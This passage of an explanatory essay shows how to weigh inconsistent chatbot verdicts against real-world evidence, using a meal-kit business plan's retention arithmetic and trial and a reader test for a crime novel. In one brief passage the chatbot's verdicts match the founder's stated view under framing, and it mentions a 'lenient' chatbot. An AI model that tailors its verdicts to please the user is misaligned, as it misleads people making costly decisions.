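A three-to-two vote is very little evidence of which verdict the model usually gives. If every possible split was equally likely beforehand, there is still a 34% chance that the model gives "weak" more often. Had all five answers been identical, the chance that the model usually gives the opposite verdict would have been 1.6%. More runs could settle which verdict is more common, although even 50 may not be enough for an unstable case.

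In both framed runs, the verdict matched the view the founder had stated. If verdicts split 60–40 regardless of framing, that would happen by chance 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), so one pair of runs doesn't establish that the framing mattered. She uses the runs to collect arguments instead. The favourable run's main point is that subscribers stay for months, and the unfavourable run's is that most leave after the introductory offer.

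The second model's verdict is steady, and its list of assumptions explains why. The first model accepted the plan's figure that 8% of subscribers cancel each week, while the second assumed 20%. If a share $c$ of subscribers cancels after each weekly box, the average customer buys $1/c$ boxes. With a margin of $m$ on each box and a cost of $a$ to win each customer, the average profit per customer, before rent and wages, is

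$$\frac{m}{c} - a$$

The plan prices each box at £45 and allows £22 for ingredients, £3 for packaging, £2 for payment fees and £8 for the courier, which leaves a margin of £10. The founder phones a courier and learns that delivery will cost £9, so the margin falls to £9. The plan puts advertising and discounts at £60 per new customer. If 8% of customers cancel each week, the average customer brings in a total margin of £112.50, for a profit of £52.50 after the £60 is subtracted. If 20% cancel, the total margin is £45, for a loss of £15. The break-even cancellation rate is 9/60, or 15% a week. The two models' disagreement about the plan is now only about the weekly cancellation rate, and neither model has that figure for her customers.

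A trial can estimate the cancellation rate. The founder recruits 40 households through the advertisements she plans to use, because friends might keep buying out of loyalty. She sells them a weekly box and counts how many pay for the fifth. If 8% cancel each week, about 72% should remain (0.92⁴), or 29 households. If 20% cancel, about 41% should remain, or 16 households. She decides in advance that 23 or more will count as a pass.

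If the true weekly cancellation rate is 8%, she has a 98.2% chance of reaching 23, and if it is 20%, she has a 2.6% chance. A pass would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 38, whereas approval from the lenient chatbot in the earlier calculation multiplied the odds on a good idea by 1.2. The trial is less decisive near the break-even point. If 14% cancel each week, which is barely profitable, she would pass only about 42% of the time. Good retention also doesn't make the whole plan good, which is why the earlier estimate of the trial's value assumed less impressive pass rates.

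Nineteen households order the fifth box. This suggests a weekly cancellation rate of about 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11% to 24%. The advertisements also cost more than planned, at £70 per household. On these figures, an average customer brings in about £53, so the business loses about £17 on each one.

The result makes the plan's 8% very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that a meal-kit business would fail. At 11% the company would still make a small profit per customer. Cancellations may also slow once the least interested people have left, in which case four weeks of data would understate retention. The founder now knows she must win customers for less than about £53 each, keep them longer or earn more per box. She keeps her job while she tests a cheaper way of finding subscribers. Running the chatbot another hundred times would have measured more precisely how often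 its verdict is "promising", but it would have given her no new information about how many households cancel.

### A story and its intended readers

Suppose a writer asks about the first three chapters of a crime novel, and a chatbot calls them gripping in one conversation and slow in another. The writer can ask more specifically where a regular reader of crime fiction might lose interest, and why. If the chatbot replies that the detective doesn't appear until page 40, the writer can check the page number, though whether page 40 is too late depends on the readers.

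The equivalent of the household trial is to give the chapters to 12 people who read crime novels and aren't friends of the writer. The writer asks them to mark where they would have stopped, and offers the next chapter without pressing anyone to take it. If a slow passage would make 30% of such readers stop, at least two of the 12 will stop there about 91% of the time, assuming they read independently. This procedure is also an inference, and it tests whether readers keep going, not what an agent or publisher will buy. An experienced editor would be a better judge of that.

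### How much checking a decision deserves

More checking is worthwhile only if it could change the decision, so small or reversible choices need little of it. A writer who can undo a revision usually needs only one list of faults, provided they check each fault against the text. An investor can rely on one scoring pass like DealsFlow's to rank applications, because a mistake at that stage does little harm if somebody reviews a sample of the rejected ones.

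Someone deciding whether to resign from a job, spend savings or abandon a finished novel needs evidence from outside the chatbot. A writer may also need it before sending a manuscript to a favourite agent, because an agent who has turned it down may not read it again. When no trial is possible, a founder can limit her losses from a wrong verdict, for example by renting a kitchen by the day before she signs a lease.
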